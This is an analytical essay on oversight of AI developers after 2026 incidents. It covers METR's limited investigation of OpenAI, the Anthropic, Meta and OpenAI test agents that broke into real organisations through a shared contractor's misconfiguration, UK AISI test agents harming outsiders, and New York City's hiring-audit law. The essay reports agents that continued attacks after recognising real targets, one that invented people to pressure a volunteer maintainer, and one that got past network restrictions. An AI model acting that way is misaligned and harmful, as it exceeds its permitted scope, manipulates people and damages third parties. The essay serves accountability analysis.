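However, the investigation left out much of what an accident inspector would normally examine. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

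OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes the removal. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows how dependence on access can influence even an investigator that takes no fee.

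Another problem was that the team relied on AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 records, because most were extremely long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the reading agents made errors and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and it couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, later wrote that their results were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

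METR improved its access by asking for more. OpenAI had planned for two days on site and first supplied about 285 records that it had selected. After METR pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a larger set of 1,196 records, which included some of the earlier ones. An auditor with no legal powers can evidently get more evidence from a cooperative developer, but METR still couldn't question the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away.

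### Anthropic looks back and finds three break-ins

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found that its models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened:

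- Claude Opus 4.7 entered a company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The testing contractor, Irregular, ran the environment in all three cases, and a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both could have checked the connection beforehand or read the records more carefully afterwards. Each may have relied on the other to do so, though Anthropic's account doesn't establish this.

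Anthropic told Irregular and the organisations it could reach three days after finding the break-ins, and told the public three days later. The delay in finding them was much longer, since evidence of the April incidents had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. The search that found the break-ins took about a day, so the effort involved doesn't explain why nobody had done it before.

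Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. At first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. But a month later it blamed the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as its own security practices, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic moved 150 engineers to work mainly on security and announced new rules for outside testers.

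The change in diagnosis was justified. The unreleased model stopped when it realised it was attacking a real company, but Opus 4.7 realised the same thing and carried on. Fixing only the internet connection would not have changed that behaviour. Even so, Anthropic says in its September assessment that it remains difficult to reliably identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

### One contractor, three developers

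In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models, told to attack a fictional company, had broken into a real one whose website used the same name. Irregular had wrongly given the model internet access. A similar coincidence of names had led Opus 4.7 to its target, so the two developers may have used the same exercise, though neither has named the company it affected.

OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 4 August, separate from the Hugging Face breach. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular ran the environment in this case too, and that its spokesperson traced Meta's incident to the same fault as Anthropic's. Irregular said the incidents weren't escapes from a secure environment and that it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

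Three rival companies each paid for an outside check, and all three had an incident in an environment run by the same testing contractor. This is a clear example of common-cause failure, because companies that share a contractor don't provide independent checks on its methods.

More customers may have been affected. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, though this doesn't establish that Google had the same problem. When a journalist asked whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected, Irregular said its investigation was continuing and wouldn't go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

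A regulator could have required Irregular to tell every customer as soon as it learned of the fault. Irregular may have told them privately, but the public can't check. Developers that share a testing company could put the same requirement in their contracts with it, without waiting for a law.

The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own testing environment, so replacing Irregular would not have prevented it, and ITPro is wrong to trace all the incidents revealed so far to that company. The incidents all happened partly because developers tested capable agents without the safeguards used in their products and without anyone watching closely enough to stop a test in time. A new contractor that followed the same industry practices could easily repeat the mistake.

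### UK AISI's own tests go wrong

The same habits affected a government evaluator, UK AISI. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests took harmful actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project into accepting the code. The volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended narrowly on people being careful.

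The agents didn't escape, because UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. It had also turned off the developers' hacking safeguards and hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agents think they couldn't solve the task within its limits. Hugging Face's attackers had impossible tasks too, so testers should probably check that an exercise has a solution before giving it to a persistent agent.

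The timing of UK AISI's trouble is hard to excuse because it began four days after OpenAI publicly announced that agents in a hacking test had attacked another company. Anthropic had already stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, but neither its account nor UK AISI's mentions a warning between the two organisations. If Anthropic had quickly warned everyone testing its models, UK AISI might have switched off internet access in time.

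UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, told the software platform GitHub what had happened and published its account on 4 August. Detection took about three days, compared with about three months for Anthropic's earliest break-in. But general network monitoring caught the agents, because nothing was monitoring the test itself. UK AISI is now adding live monitoring and requiring a specific reason for any internet access.

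The incident also raises the question of who should review an evaluator. UK AISI wants METR to review what happened. Anthropic was also planning a METR review of its own incidents, and METR had already investigated OpenAI. One small organisation could become the main outside reviewer of all three. METR may be the best choice each time, but any blind spot in its methods would affect every review.

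### How long did outsiders wait to hear?

An AI agent also gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face breach. Notice of the Medicare access came on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after it happened. By then the public had known for seven weeks that agents under test could attack outsiders.

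The dates alone don't show who discovered the access or how long that person or company kept quiet. A company that finds an old incident in September and reports it the next day has behaved much better than one that had known since June. To judge a delay fairly, investigators need to know at least when the incident happened, when someone recognised it and when the affected organisation heard about it. Anthropic's account gives all three dates for its break-ins, at least roughly, and other developers could easily do the same.

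Existing data breach laws fit these incidents poorly. Australia's law, for example, generally makes the organisation that holds personal information responsible for reporting a serious breach. If the organisation doesn't notice the breach, as happened at two that Claude models entered, the process can't start until the developer discloses it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. However, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that exposes only data might not qualify unless it also involves something else the law's definition covers, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

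### Did a cloud provider catch anything?

No public record shows a cloud provider detecting or stopping any of these incidents. OpenAI credits its own security tools and evidence from Hugging Face with uncovering the July breach, although OpenAI's agents had also tampered with systems that the company ran in a public cloud.

The closest thing to a response from a cloud provider came from Modal, which rents out computers for running code. OpenAI's agents had used a Modal customer's application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

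Bubna's defence is fair, but it also explains why cloud providers are unlikely to notice such attacks. Providers watch for threats to their own platforms, and customers are responsible for what they run there. In the hacking tests, the developer was a legitimate customer doing a kind of work it did regularly. A provider couldn't tell from bills and records of computing use that a test had spread to someone else's systems.

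Other outsiders caught some of the problems. Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself, a volunteer rejected the code from UK AISI's agent, and the public library where Mythos 5 had placed its harmful software removed it automatically after about an hour. Each was protecting something specific. A cloud provider could do something similar during AI tests by blocking all outside addresses except those the developer had told it in advance that the agents should contact.

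### What made companies change?

Inspectors, publicity and companies' own discoveries all led to changes, but mostly different ones.

| Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in 2025 | CAISI's finding |
| OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in 2025 | UK AISI's reports |
| OpenAI gave METR more time and records | METR's questions about gaps in the evidence |
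| OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and restricted its research systems | Its own alert and Hugging Face's evidence |
| Anthropic searched its old records and stopped its hacking tests | OpenAI's public announcement, then Anthropic's own findings |
| Anthropic set new rules for outside testers | Its own findings and UK AISI's incident |
| UK AISI restricted agents' internet access | Its own security monitoring |

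Inspectors got specific faults repaired, but the wider changes of 2026 came after incidents that no government evaluator or auditor had found while inspecting a developer. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to discover within three days what months of normal checks by two companies had missed. The cause of Anthropic's new rules is less clear, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses its own incidents and UK AISI's together, so both probably contributed.

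OpenAI also paused some of its training twice, and no inspector is known to have ordered either pause. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got past network restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI's restrictions were still inadequate two months after the Hugging Face breach.

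The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating AI developers. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so publicity about the breach can't have prompted it. The FTC can demand documents, a power that METR and the US government's model testers lack. But an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and none of the changes in the table can be traced to this one.

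California sued OpenAI after the company had made most of its announced repairs, so the suit can't have caused those repairs. A court could still make some of them compulsory or order more. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number should be treated with care because organisations count incidents differently. UK AISI describes 19 actions in ten runs as one incident, while Anthropic counts six runs as three incidents.

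OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators in the same week as the suit. ITPro interprets the company's reference to the White House accord as an admission that political pressure forced it to act. OpenAI's statement contains no such admission, but pressure is a more likely explanation than a new discovery by an inspector.

The suit could also make developers more reluctant to share information. OpenAI published a long report on its own mistakes, and a company's lawyers might now advise against doing so. Governments could reduce this danger by lowering penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly, and by penalising concealment heavily enough that companies are better off disclosing.

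### New York City's audit law

Frontier developers have faced few compulsory audits, but employers in New York City have faced them since July 2023. Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer may use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

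The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software, though laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, or under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The count was early and doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated hiring software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. New York City's rules apply only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions,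 including a person's. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by deciding that its managers have the final say, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

A frontier developer could use a similar gap if a law required audits only for models above some level of danger and let developers measure the danger themselves. Inspectors could not tell from a missing audit alone whether the model was below that level or the developer had broken the law. A simple public statement of why the developer considered the model exempt would at least give them something to challenge.

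In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and received only two about the software in its first two years of enforcement. The low number is unsurprising, because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. People who did want to complain could have trouble reaching the right office. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline about such software, it misdirected 75% of their calls.

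The comptroller's review worked well as nested oversight because it repeated the city's checks instead of just reading its procedures. It also examined the same 32 companies, which made the comparison much more convincing because the choice of companies couldn't explain the difference in results.
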